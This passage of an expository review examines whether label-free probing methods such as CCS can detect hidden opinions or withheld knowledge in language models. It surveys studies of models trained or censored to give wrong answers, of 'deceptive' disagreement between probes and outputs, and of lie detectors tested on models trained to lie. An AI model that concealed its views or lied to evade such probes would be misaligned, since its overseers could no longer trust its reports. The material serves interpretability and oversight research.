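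These correlations make the directions look more alike than they are. Compared directly, the value direction had a similarity of only 0.556 with the one for word tone and 0.640 with the one for letter order, where 1 would mean the same direction. The two kinds of figure are compatible. Suppose the activations in the alphabet task have a standard deviation of σ along their own top component, and of τ along the part of the value direction that is perpendicular to it. If the similarity is c, the projections have a correlation of

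cσ / √(c²σ² + (1 − c²)τ²)

With c = 0.64 and σ ten times as large as τ, the correlation is 0.993. With c = 0.2, it would still be 0.90. A high correlation between projections therefore mostly shows that the alphabet task has one dominant component and that the value direction isn't perpendicular to it. A similarity of 0.6 is still far higher than two random directions would have, so the directions do overlap, but only partly.

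The overlap means that an opinion such as "Rent caps help tenants in the short term" can score highly because the model tends to endorse it, or because the model represents it as pleasant or true. Lu and colleagues found that pushing activations along the direction could also make the model defend false claims, for instance that "ice" comes before "house" because "i" comes before "h". This suggests that the direction reflects a general tendency to agree more than political opinions.

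In most of the models, the direction predicted the model's own answers about letter order better than the correct ones. Gemma 2 9B answered 51% correctly, and the direction predicted its answers with an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.706 for the truth. The exception was Qwen2.5-72B, which answered 78% correctly but had an AUROC of 0.999 for the truth and 0.938 for its own answers. This hints that a direction of this kind could sometimes reveal an evaluation that doesn't appear in the model's output. The mismatch was detectable here because the order of the alphabet is known.

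Hu and colleagues used contrast pairs of a different sort. They had GPT-4o write left-leaning and right-leaning statements about 970 news headlines, and then tried to detect the leaning of new statements from the activations of eight models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives accuracies for five of the models, averaged over four areas of politics, with the best layer in each case:

| Model | Top principal component (%) | Difference between average left and right activations (%) | Probe trained with labels (%) |
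|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B | 50 | 64 | 92 |
| Mistral 7B | 54 | 89 | 95 |
| Gemma 7B | 66 | 87 | 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84 | 92 | 96 |
| Llama 3 8B | 84 | 92 | 96 |

A probe trained with labels can detect political leaning in all these models, but the top principal component captures it well in only two. This may be partly because standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average of its inputs. If every input is a "left minus right" difference, that step removes the average difference, which is what separates the two sides. Randomly reversing half the pairs would avoid this.

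The directions also mixed up different kinds of left and right. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the label-free direction for economic equality, a left-wing idea, correlated at 0.85 with the direction for state authority over civil matters, which Hu and colleagues class as right-wing. At layer 28, the correlation was −0.17. Even a perfect direction of this kind would identify only the political leaning of the statement the model has just read, not whether the model agrees with it.

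A search without any pairs did worse. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, collected 6,637 questions in ten areas, including gun control, immigration and economic inequality. They clustered the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and chose the number of clusters using a standard measure of separation. Two clusters scored best in every area, but they overlapped heavily, with scores of 0.09 to 0.26, where 1 is ideal. The clusters tended to separate yes-or-no questions from open-ended ones, or narrow factual questions from broad policy ones, and were nearly the same in all ten areas.

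Probes trained with labels could detect which values a question involved, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.78. Pan and colleagues conclude that the information lies along directions of low variance, which unsupervised methods miss. This is too pessimistic for CCS, because a question's format is the same in both texts of a contrast pair and would cancel out. But when they compared prompts that emphasised a particular value with neutral prompts, the directions for four different values were very similar, because they all included a general shift towards opinionated text. A researcher who used contrast pairs of committed and neutral answers could easily find that shift instead of a stance.

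A model may also have no single stance direction. Pradhan and colleagues trained probes on labels for the side a model itself takes on a question. The probes worked on subjects outside their training, but the best direction differed between subjects. CCS trained on a mixture of rents, abortion and immigration would have to find a compromise between these directions, or something else that the subjects have in common.

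### Moral judgements and well-being

Label-free work on morality is older than CCS. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) looked for a "moral direction" in BERT, using descriptions of things one should and shouldn't do. It used the top principal component, which accounted for 25.64% of the variance, as its moral score. The next two components had almost no correlation with people's moral ratings. Another model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, had several moral directions and no clear single one, so the BERT result is not a general property of language models.

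Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, applied the method to a part of the ETHICS dataset in which crowdworkers ranked everyday scenarios by how pleasant they would be for a typical American. For example, eating a sour apple ranks above eating a laundry detergent pod. The top principal component of OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 ranked 73.9% of the pairs correctly, compared with 74.6% for BERT-large trained on the full set of labels. With a single component, the labels were used only to choose a sign and a threshold. Using 300 components raised accuracy to 81.8%, but the labels then also determined how to weight the components.

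The 73.9% comes from one of the better combinations among 14 models, five prompts and two ways of computing the components. Comparing the two scenarios directly, as with contrast pairs, helped only a little. Freire and colleagues point out that choosing the data is itself a form of supervision, because the dataset's creators designed it to isolate pleasantness. The same is true of the matched pairs in PA-CCS, and would be true of any statements designed to differ only in political stance.

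Text-embedding-ada-002 also shows clearly that a model can represent a value without holding it. It converts text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, and doesn't answer questions. It can represent that an apple is nicer than a detergent pod without having any preference to state or conceal. Together with the COPA example, this result suggests that CCS applied to opinions could pick up pleasantness, which is evidently prominent enough in several models for a label-free method to find.

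The best scores on moral questions come from a method that uses no probe. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used ICM to label moral claims with four pretrained models. On a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced judgements about everyday behaviour, the labels matched people's judgements at least 81% of the time with every model. Results on ETHICS depended on the kind of morality. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

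| Model and task | Without examples | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, common-sense morality | 67 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, common-sense morality | 65 | 86 |
| Mistral 7B, comparisons of well-being | 49 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparisons of well-being | 52 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, comparisons of well-being | 76 | 82 |

Alizadeh and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that models acquire moral reasoning before they are trained as assistants. But the labels come from people, and ETHICS excludes ambiguous cases. Agreement with the labels shows that a model represents what most annotators consider wrong, such as feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat. A model could do this equally well without sharing the annotators' judgement. The excluded cases would make it easier to tell whether a model shares that judgement, but they have no agreed answers to score against.

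Alizadeh and colleagues tested social bias with a benchmark from Delphi, an earlier experiment in teaching models morality. The benchmark combines 38 human rights with 213 social identities in claims such as "women have the right to equal pay", and they counted how often a model failed to affirm the right. The failure rate was 12% for pretrained models and 10% for chat models, but only 4% with ICM. All the models failed less often when the claims said that people should have the right. However, affirming the right is always the desired answer, so labelling every claim "True" would give a perfect score. ICM rewards labels that are easy to predict from one another, and identical labels are the easiest to predict, so the low failure rate may be due as much to this preference as to any reduction in bias.

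## Studies in which activations and outputs disagree

A claim that a model has a hidden opinion requires a gap between its activations and its outputs. Most studies that measure such gaps concern facts, because researchers can then tell whether the activations or the outputs are correct. These studies all use labels at some stage, if only to determine a direction's sign.

### Models trained to answer wrongly

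In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately created a disagreement between activations and outputs, so that they would know which answer the model was not giving. Their Quirky Models, on which EleutherAI tested VINC-S, answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob. Bob's errors follow a fixed rule in each task. In the addition task, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In another task, he places a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

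As in the VINC-S test, the probes learned from Alice's easy questions and faced Bob's hard ones, to imitate a researcher who can check only easy answers. Mallen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between wrong and right answers each probe closed:

share recovered = (A − A_floor) / (A_ceiling − A_floor)

A is the probe's AUROC for the correct answers. The floor of 0.53 comes from a probe trained to give Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling of 0.87 comes from a probe trained to give the correct answers in Alice's prompts.

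| Method | Use of labels | Share recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Training | 75 |
| Difference between average activations on contrast pairs | Training | 72 |
| CCS | Sign only | 54 |
| Top principal component of the differences | Sign only | 54 |
| Top principal component, using all questions | Sign only | 36 |
| CCS, trained on all questions | Sign only | 15 |

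The activations clearly contained the withheld answers. A probe trained on correct answers in Bob's prompts had an AUROC of 0.862, almost the same as for Alice's. CCS recovered part of this information, with an AUROC of about 0.71, compared with 0.79 for the best labelled probe.

The last two rows are discouraging for label-free methods, which should benefit from being able to train on questions nobody can check. When Mallen and colleagues added those questions, CCS lost most of its benefit, possibly because the larger training set mixes Alice's prompts with Bob's and so gives the probe more features it could fit instead of truth.

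CCS also needed uniform prompts. On Mistral 7B, it recovered 67% of the gap when every question in a task used the same template, but −1% when each question used one of ten or more varied templates. Ending all the varied prompts with "Is the statement factually correct?" raised the figure to 52%. Logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 83% even with the varied templates. Political statements collected from real sources would vary at least as much in style.

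One advantage of the label-free methods is that they rarely switched to Bob's answers. A CCS probe that did well on Alice's easy questions generally did well on Bob's hard ones too. Labelled probes were less predictable, and in later layers they sometimes followed the model's output. A researcher looking for an opinion that the output doesn't express would want a probe that avoids this.

But a probe that disagrees with the output hasn't necessarily found what the model believes. Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts and applied them to Alice's prompts, where the model answers correctly. These probes did not follow the output either, which suggests that the activations carry Bob's wrong answer even when the model gives the right one. This doesn't mean that the model believes Bob's answer. For some tasks the result is unsurprising, because a model may well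 represent a city's longitude whoever the prompt names.

The wording of the tasks also makes it harder to say that a model is withholding an answer. Several prompts, for example, ask whether Bob *thinks* a city is in the northern hemisphere, so an answer that is wrong about the city correctly reports his belief. The experiments in which Alice avoids the word "company" have a similar problem.

Mallen and colleagues had more success with a less ambitious goal, detecting that something unusual is happening without recovering the answer. They modelled how the probe outputs from every layer vary on Alice's easy questions, then flagged questions whose outputs fell far outside that pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. The detector probably responded to the model's behaviour and not only to the name "Bob", because it did worse on the three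 tasks where fine-tuning had hardly changed the model's answers.

### Disagreement without concealment

A gap that nobody has built into a model can have more ordinary causes than a withheld answer. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared two ways of getting answers from GPT2-XL and GPT-J. One was to read off the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, and the other was to apply a linear probe, trained with labels, to the last layer. They also tried a weighted average of the two. These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

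| Dataset | Model's answers (%) | Probe (%) | Weighted average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches) | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe is always more accurate, which had led some researchers to compare the models to people who know the truth and say something else. Liu and colleagues examined how confident each side was when the two disagreed, and defined three kinds of disagreement:

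- **Confabulation:** the model's answer is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
- **Heterogeneity:** the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others.
- **"Deception":** the model's answer is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues keep the quotation marks because they don't claim that the models intend anything.

Only the last kind of disagreement resembles a hidden belief, and it was rare on BoolQ and SciQ. On those datasets, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, meaning its confidence more closely matched how often it was right. For example, on a question about rent caps, a model might give "Agree" a probability of 0.55 while a probe gives it 0.45. These probabilities fall on opposite sides of the 0.5 threshold, but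 both are close to even.

On SciQ, the weighted average of the probe and the output was almost two points more accurate than the probe alone. If the output merely masked a real answer held in the activations, adding it to the probe should not have improved accuracy. The output must therefore contain correct information that the linear probe misses. Liu and colleagues attribute most disagreements to different prediction pathways inside the model.

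CREAK was the exception, with a significant number of confident contradictions. But GPT-J's own answers there were no better than chance, and Liu and colleagues used only one prompt template. They think better prompts would probably change this result considerably. If a model doesn't interpret the prompt correctly, its output can look like concealment.

The comparison was also uneven, because the probes were trained on many labelled examples and the models were given none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of examples, its answers scored 6.9 points higher than the original model's probe on SciQ and 4.0 higher on CREAK, but 1.7 lower on BoolQ. A study of opinions would have the same problem if it compared a probe trained on hundreds of policy statements with the model's reply to a single question.

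Neither GPT2-XL nor GPT-J was trained as a chat assistant, so these results do not rule out concealment in later models. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied models that developers had trained to suppress facts the models sometimes state correctly. They found that linear probes trained on unrelated labelled data could flag the models' false answers.

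### Knowledge of other people's opinions

The largest measured gap on opinions concerns what groups of people think. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang (2026) gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters prompts that named one of 22 demographic groups and asked one of 321 survey questions. They compared the models' answers with the group's real answers. They also trained linear probes on the models' activations to predict what share of the group chose each option. The probes were supervised, with real survey results as labels.

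The probes came 52 to 66% closer to the survey results than the outputs did. That figure is easy to misread as a gain in accuracy. Jahanparast and colleagues measured distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ π_k log(π_k / p_k)

where π_k is the share of the group that chose option k and p_k is the predicted share. Suppose 70% of a group supports rent caps and the model's output puts the figure at 90%. The divergence is 0.154. A probe that estimated 84% would have a divergence of 0.061, an improvement of 60%, although it would still be 14 points too high.

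Jahanparast and colleagues traced the gap to the unembedding, the final step that converts the last activation into a probability for each possible next word. Information about the groups' opinions appeared rapidly in the middle layers and was still available just before that step. When they fine-tuned only the unembedding, the outputs recovered most of what the probes had gained. The model seems to have converted the information poorly into answer probabilities, and nothing suggests that it was holding the information back.

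The way outputs were measured may also exaggerate the gap between activations and outputs. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models can describe a group's spread of opinion in words better than they can reproduce it by answering as a member of the group. Evaluations based on answer probabilities can therefore substantially underestimate what a model can report. Asking "What percentage of renters support this?" might reveal some of the knowledge that the probes found.

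Each prompt names a group, and each probe learns to predict that group's answers, so the gap, whatever its size, is not evidence of the model's own opinions. Jahanparast and colleagues also found attention-head features that respond selectively to particular groups. Altering these features moved the outputs closer to or further from one group's views, so the models use this information.

### Truth directions that shift with context

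A gap between activations and outputs is easier to interpret if the probe gives a stable reading. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested the stability of probe readings by placing a premise before each statement. For example, the premise "December is during the winter for New York" supports the claim that New York's days are shortest in December. They compared relevant premises with unrelated ones and with premises whose letters they had replaced with random characters.

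Besides labelled probes, they used CCS and a new variant that was more stable. The variant looks for a direction θ of length one that makes the two activations in a pair mirror images of each other. It minimises

Σ |x⁺ − Px⁻|², where P = I − 2θθᵀ

and P reflects a point across the plane perpendicular to θ. Expanding the square gives

Σ |x⁺ − x⁻|² + 4 Σ (θ · x⁺)(θ · x⁻)

Only the second sum depends on θ, so the variant finds the same direction as the gain version of Schouten and Bloem's eigenvalue method when both use the same centring.

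The next table shows results for Llama-2-7b on school science questions, at the layer where each probe was most accurate. The last column is the size of an unrelated premise's effect on the score divided by the size of a relevant premise's effect, so a good probe would have a value near zero.

| Probe | Premises in the training texts? | Accuracy with a relevant premise (%) | Relative effect of an unrelated premise |
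|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free variant | No | 63 | 1.22 |
| Logistic regression (labelled) | No | 93 | 0.90 |
| Label-free variant | Yes | 87 | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression (labelled) | Yes | 96 | 0.58 |

Relevant premises mostly moved the scores in the right direction. For the labelled probe trained without premises, a statement's average score rose from 0.50 to 0.78 after a supporting premise and fell to 0.24 after a contradicting one. But unrelated premises moved the scores about as far. The unrelated premises in this dataset came from a pool of sentences that had seemed potentially relevant, so some may have had a legitimate influence. However, random characters had effects of similar size, which relevance can't explain.

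Schouten and colleagues conclude that when researchers use current truth probes to attribute beliefs to models, those attributions don't faithfully reflect what the models compute. The probes or the models could be at fault, though the team thinks a flaw in any one kind of probe is a less likely explanation because several kinds gave similar results. The team also found no layer where a probe was accurate but insensitive to the premise. If opinions behave the same way, researchers may be unable to read a model's stance on rent caps anywhere in the model independently of the surrounding text.

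In Llama-2-13b, Schouten and colleagues shifted the activations of a premise along the probe's direction towards "false" and measured the effect on the statement after it. The probe's probability for statements that the premise supported fell by up to about ten percentage points. This shows that the model uses the direction when it combines sentences, even though irrelevant text also affects it.

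Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far the truth direction turns when a prompt includes background information. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for a completion labeled false from the activation for one labeled true, then calculated the angle between the differences with and without the information. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the two directions were almost perpendicular in early layers and closest in the middle layers. The angle was larger when the information contradicted what the model had learned in training than when it agreed.

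Adarsh and colleagues note that the angle never reached zero, but this is weak evidence for separate representations, because almost any change to a prompt alters the activations slightly. They also cite research in which probes trained on plain factual statements still worked on questions about a supplied passage. The two findings are compatible because if a direction turns by 60 degrees, projections onto the old direction are half as large but keep their sign, so a probe can still classify correctly.

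*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation, based on a single-layer language model, for why a model's representation of truth might depend on the neighbouring sentences. In the training data, true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. Tracking which kind of text it is processing helps the model predict the next words, and a truth direction emerges. Opinions also cluster, since an article that supports rent caps is likely to support other tenant protections. A model would therefore learn to track political camp for the same reason, whether or not it takes a side.

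### Stated stances that depend on the question

The outputs being compared with activations also change with the prompt. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, list prompt features that earlier studies found to change a model's stated political position, including paraphrasing, the answer format, the order of the options and the user's identity. They therefore used seven prompts to ask nine models about 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries. Five prompts were multiple-choice questions about agreement, support and similar attitudes. The other two were instructions to write a reply to the post or a comment on it.

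They keep a stance only if it passes a consistency filter. The five multiple-choice answers count as a clear signal only if at least four agree and none is on the opposite side. They then compare this signal with the two written responses and discard any case that contains both support and opposition, or in which no two methods agree. Some of the discarded contradictions may be measurement errors, because another model judges the stance of the written responses. When human annotators checked that model's labels, 31 of 35 were correct for replies and 28 of 35 for comments.

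Even changing whose view a question asks for can determine whether a model states its own. Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, asked eight models 104 questions, each worded in five ways, and measured the share of sentences that expressed the model's own stance. One wording asked what experts generally hold, and another asked for the model's personal position "as an agent with your own views". GLM-5 gave a balanced account when asked for its "take" on the role of expertise in policy decisions, but argued for one side when asked for its personal position.

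Liu and Ren regard this flexibility as desirable if the direction of the stance stays the same, and answering two different questions differently is not inconsistent. But a researcher who used only the neutral wording might conclude that a probe had revealed a hidden opinion when the model would have stated it on request. Liu and Ren also found that phrases such as "I think" could become much more common without a matching change in the stance expressed, so counting such phrases is a poor way to tell whether a model has committed to a stance.

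Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found that asking survey questions in the language of a country's questionnaire moved the models' answers towards that country's opinions, and worked better than existing steering methods.

A model can change its answer when a user pushes back. Qi (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, challenged four models on 12 claims about health science, varying the authority of the source and the quality of the evidence. The models differed widely in how readily they gave way, although none moved much towards clearly false claims. In two open-weight models, the differences were associated with internal uncertainty, but the measure of uncertainty differed between the two. An unstable answer may therefore reflect the lack of a settled view, which is a simpler explanation than that the model abandoned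 a firm view under pressure. The models' resistance to clearly false claims would not stabilise opinions on rent caps, where neither side is clearly false.

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* found that the stances large models state are nonetheless fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and across English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Models without assistant training were more consistent than their fine-tuned versions. On related questions about the same topic, the base version of Llama 3 was about 60% more consistent than the chat version. Part of the inconsistency therefore seems to come from assistant training, which people also suspect of hiding models' opinions.

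A model's answers can vary with the wording of the question, so a gap between a probe and those answers needs explaining only if it is larger than this variation. Suppose a model gives the same stance under two wordings for 85 of 100 policy statements and switches sides on the other 15. A probe that disagrees with the answers to the first wording on 15 statements differs from them no more than the answers to the second wording do.

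## What a direction can establish about a hidden opinion

A probe's score alone doesn't show that a model holds a hidden opinion. Suppose a researcher trains a CCS probe on 600 policy statements, and it gives "The city should cap rents" a score of 0.88 for agreement. When the researcher asks about rent caps, the model lists arguments on both sides and declines to choose. To conclude that the model secretly favours rent caps, the researcher needs more than the score: the conclusion depends on several other claims that could be false even if the probe's loss is very low.

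### The steps from a direction to an opinion

Written out in full, the inference has seven steps:

1. Some direction gives the two texts of each contrast pair opposite scores, on new pairs as well as on the training pairs.
2. The scores depend on what a statement proposes, whatever its wording and whichever answer word follows it.
3. The direction tracks agreement with the proposal and not some other property of it.
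4. The agreement is the model's own.
5. The end of the direction where rent caps land means "agree".
6. The model uses this information when it produces text.
7. The model's answers, across many ways of asking, do not express the same stance.

CCS training aims only at the first step. The common rival explanations accept that step and break a later one:

| Rival explanation | What the probe would detect | Step that fails |
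|---|---|---|
| Answer word | Whether the text ends in "Agree" | 2 |
| Tone | Whether the answer suits a pleasantly worded statement | 2 |
| Social approval | Whether the answer is an acceptable one to give in public | 3 |
| A character's view | Whether the answer matches what a tenant in the prompt thinks | 4 |
| A group's view | Whether the answer matches what left-wing voters think | 4 |

Tone can also make step 3 fail, because some proposals are pleasant however they are worded, like the pleasant events that CCS picked out in COPA. The hardest alternative to rule out is that the probe has found the view of a character or group instead of the model's own. Such a probe would still respond to the statement's content and track someone's agreement with it. It might even pass a test of whether the model uses the direction, since a model writing in a tenant's voice has to draw on what tenants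 think.

Huben (2022), in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, describes how information about the answer word could survive centring, which should remove it. A feature might be 1 for texts ending in "Agree" and −1 for texts ending in "Disagree", except that a random 1% of the values have the wrong sign. The "Agree" texts then average 0.98, so centring moves most of them to 0.02 and the few exceptions to −1.98. For the "Disagree" texts, the signs are reversed. The sign still identifies the answer word 99% of the time, and a probe that magnifies the feature enough has an average loss of about 0.03, compared with 0.2 for a probe that gives every text a score of 0.4.

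Such a probe would output "agree" for about 98% of all statements, which makes the fault easy to spot. The feature also has to be very reliable, because the loss rises to 0.27 when 10% of cases are exceptions. Burns told Huben by email that the method didn't seem to find features like this in practice, though some of Levinstein and Herrmann's probes later detected negation despite centring.

### Coherence without ownership

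Levinstein and Herrmann also have a conceptual argument against CCS, which would apply even if centring worked perfectly. For any statement x and any property P, the rules of probability guarantee that

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x, or not P(x)) = 1

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that coherence cannot isolate truth, because "true and commonly believed" is as coherent as "true". They think a probe might instead find other properties, such as "true and socially acceptable to assert" or "believed by person X".

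The equation proves slightly less about CCS than it seems to, because it compares "x is true and commonly believed" with its exact logical opposite, whereas a contrast pair contains x and the negation of x. If x is true but few people believe it, neither text is both true and commonly believed, so both should score near zero, which the consistency loss penalises. "Believed by person X" avoids this penalty if the person has made up their mind, because someone who supports rent caps accepts one text and rejects the other. It is also the more worrying rival for opinions.

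Stricter tests of coherence would remove some candidate directions. For example, a researcher could check whether two statements that are each classified as accepted are still classified that way when joined with "and". A direction for majority opinion could fail this test, because if 60% of voters want rent caps and 60% want a new motorway, as few as 20% may want both. A direction for one landlord's views, or for those of a party with a settled programme, would pass.

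Levinstein and Herrmann also explain why a probe can use information from a model without detecting what the model believes. In their analogy, a forecaster has an uncle who is reliably wrong about share prices. The forecaster does well by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the resulting forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, and the uncle buys shares according to his own predictions. The analogy is about probes trained with labels, but it applies equally to a label-free probe if the model does not use the feature that the probe detects.

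In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein therefore set four requirements for a belief-like representation. It should be accurate where the facts are known, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. This approach is workable for facts. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied the requirements to probes for truth and found strong accuracy and moderate coherence. Training on diverse data produced directions that worked across subjects, and pushing activations along them reliably changed what the models did.

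The accuracy requirement does not apply to opinions, and it is the only one of the four that ties the representation to something outside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the problem to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts with whether it is raining and leaves monetary policy for later. A researcher could similarly start with opinions that hardly anyone disputes, such as that torture is wrong. But landlords and tenants share those opinions, so the researcher can't use them to tell whose opinions the direction tracks.

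### Burns's short list of candidates

Burns's companion essay accepts that CCS might find "what a human would say" and argues that the problem is manageable. The argument concerns future models that know more than people do. It relies on four hypotheses:

- The model will consistently represent only a few features that behave like truth.
- Researchers can find all of them, for example by training one probe and then searching for others uncorrelated with it.
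- One of these features is what the model itself takes to be true.
- A little extra information, obtained without labels, is enough to pick it out.

Burns imagines needing one to three bits, enough to choose among two to eight candidates, and adds that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, probably wouldn't be very different. Burns expects so few because, when a model reads a question and an answer, it helps to represent whether the answer is true and whether a human would think so, but it rarely helps to work out whether Bill Gates in particular would, unless the prompt mentions him.

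Burns suggests distinguishing the model's view from a human's with questions that are too hard for people. On these questions, the feature for the human's view should give probabilities near 50–50, while the feature for the model's own view should give confident answers. CCS would need some adjustment for this, because its confidence loss would hide the human's uncertainty. If the model also represents what a misaligned AI would say, Burns proposes looking for signs of deliberate lying. A system that lies should keep track of when it does so, which would make its lies easier to predict from its own representations than from those of the honest candidate.

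Farquhar and colleagues reply that the list is unlikely to be short. Language models can represent many features, and representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps them predict text from the internet. Elsewhere they suggest that a capable model might simulate an agent almost identical to itself but wrong about the one point in question, because imagining that one is wrong is a useful way to reason.

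Huben made a similar objection in 2022, based on how well GPT models play roles. There might be hundreds of candidates rather than three, including an anarcho-syndicalist and a "banal-liberal" one. They would overlap in complicated ways, and most might be wrong. Huben added that the 2022 tests measured whether CCS gave correct answers, which measures what the model knows only if the model knows all the correct answers.

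Nobody has made the list, so neither side can settle the number. Much of the evidence that models represent other people's views comes from prompts that mention those people, as in the survey study that named demographic groups. This fits Burns's exception for Bill Gates. Huben also allows that a model's own knowledge might have a stronger signal than the alternatives. Zhu and colleagues provide a hint of this for facts. Across models and tasks, the linear representations they found favoured the all-knowing observer's belief over the character's.

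A prompt can give a model a character without naming one. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained labelled probes for factuality on Gemma 3 27B. Their first probe reversed after a user declared an "opposite day" and the conversation included a few opposite answers as examples. A probe for ethics reversed too. They then added opposite-day prompts to the training data to find a more robust direction. Over a long conversation about the model's consciousness, the new probe's scores stayed roughly the same for general science questions but reversed for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?"

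Replaying a script written by another model produced similar changes, while a science-fiction story presented as a story had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the representations may change with the role the conversation prompts the model to play. If so, a list of whose opinion a direction could represent, made at the start of a conversation, might be wrong by the end.

### Choosing a candidate when no fact can decide

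If Burns is right that ten bits are manageable, a list of hundreds of candidates is manageable too, provided that researchers have some way of getting the bits. Each bit requires a question on which the candidates differ and to which the researcher knows the model's own answer.

Unlike opinions, factual questions have answers that a direction can be checked against, even if no human knows them yet. One can wait for an election result or run a long calculation. Burns's test, which uses questions too hard for humans to separate their views from the model's, also fails for opinions. Landlords aren't unsure about rent caps for lack of intelligence, and they may be more confident than the model. Asking harder questions about rents wouldn't make it easier to separate a left-wing voter's view from the model's either.

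Without labels, a researcher can use the model's stated opinions to judge what a direction represents. Suppose it could be either the model's own stance or the views of a moderate left-wing voter, and the two differ on five of 100 statements. The researcher keeps the candidate that matches more of the model's answers on those five. If each answer has a 15% chance of flipping with the wording, independently of the others, this picks the right candidate 97% of the time. The method therefore tolerates ordinary noise, but it requires the model to be candid about the statements that distinguish the candidates. If the model hid its opinion on those five, the researcher would choose the wrong candidate every time.

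Settled factual questions related to an opinion might also help show whether a direction represents the model's own view. Levinstein and Herrmann's examples of debatable statements include the claim that a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment, and the case for rent caps similarly rests partly on predictions about rents and new building. Landlords and tenants probably make different mistakes about the housing market. If a direction reproduced landlords' mistakes on settled questions that the model answered correctly, that would count against the direction representing the model's own view. But this test assumes that the model represents factual beliefs and policy stances along the same direction.

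Researchers could instead train a model to hold a known opinion and conceal it, then check whether a probe recovers it. This is hard to do. *Did you lie*, a test of lie detectors, found that for most existing models trained to lie, there is no good evidence that they believe the opposite of what they say. Its researchers trained 13 new models whose written reasoning did provide such evidence. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these than on models that were only prompted to lie. A concealed opinion on rent caps would presumably be no easier to detect than a concealed fact.

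Burns's argument is weaker for opinions, even if the list of candidates is short. The remaining evidence has to come from testing how a particular direction behaves.

### An audit of the rent-cap claim

The tests below use the imagined 600 statements, of which 60 concern housing. All the results are invented.

Before looking at any score for rent caps, the researcher chooses the direction's sign using 40 statements with an undisputed answer, such as "Landlords should repair dangerous wiring." If one choice of sign puts at least 30 of them on the expected sides, luck is an unlikely explanation, because coin flips would do that well with one sign or the other only about once in 450 attempts. A score of 0.88 for rent caps can then count as agreement. If the probe splits the statements 22 to 18, the sign is arbitrary, and the same score supports "this model secretly opposes rent caps" just as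 well. Some of the 40 statements should be about housing, because Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a direction could have opposite meanings in different subjects.

The researcher can compare the CCS probe with 1,000 random directions, fixing their signs with the same 40 statements. If 800 of them also put rent caps on the agreeing side, training has added little to the result for that statement. The model might still have a stance, but the activations as a whole lean towards "Agree", and tone or political camp could be the reason. The CCS probe passes the test if it is more consistent on new pairs than nearly all the random directions. Passing shows that training found a real pattern, but not what the pattern represents.

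Fifty probes trained from different random seeds should give the same answer on rent caps. If 27 return "agree" and 23 return "disagree", the researcher has no result, and picking the probe with the lowest loss doesn't help. If 49 of the 50 agree, the reading is stable, but it may not reflect the model's opinion, since the probes that followed Alice's stated opinion of film reviews were stable too.

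To test whether a probe tracks the model's own opinion, a researcher can add a sentence about a fictional person to each prompt, choosing the person's side at random, and apply the existing probe without retraining it. The sentence should avoid the answer words, for example "Maria has campaigned against limits on rents for years." It should also give no reasons, since a good argument might legitimately change the model's stance. If the score for rent caps follows Maria's side, the claim that the probe tracks the model's own agreement fails, even if the probe does track agreement. If the score stays near 0.88, the probe isn't tracking Maria's opinion, though it may still track the opinion of someone the prompt doesn't mention.

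Retraining the probe on the modified prompts is also worthwhile. If the new probe learns Maria's view, that shows how easily training can be diverted, but it doesn't prove that the original probe had the same fault. The results of Lampinen and colleagues also suggest measuring the score again after a conversation in which the model has played a landlord. If the score has reversed, the claim can at most be about the model in a particular role.

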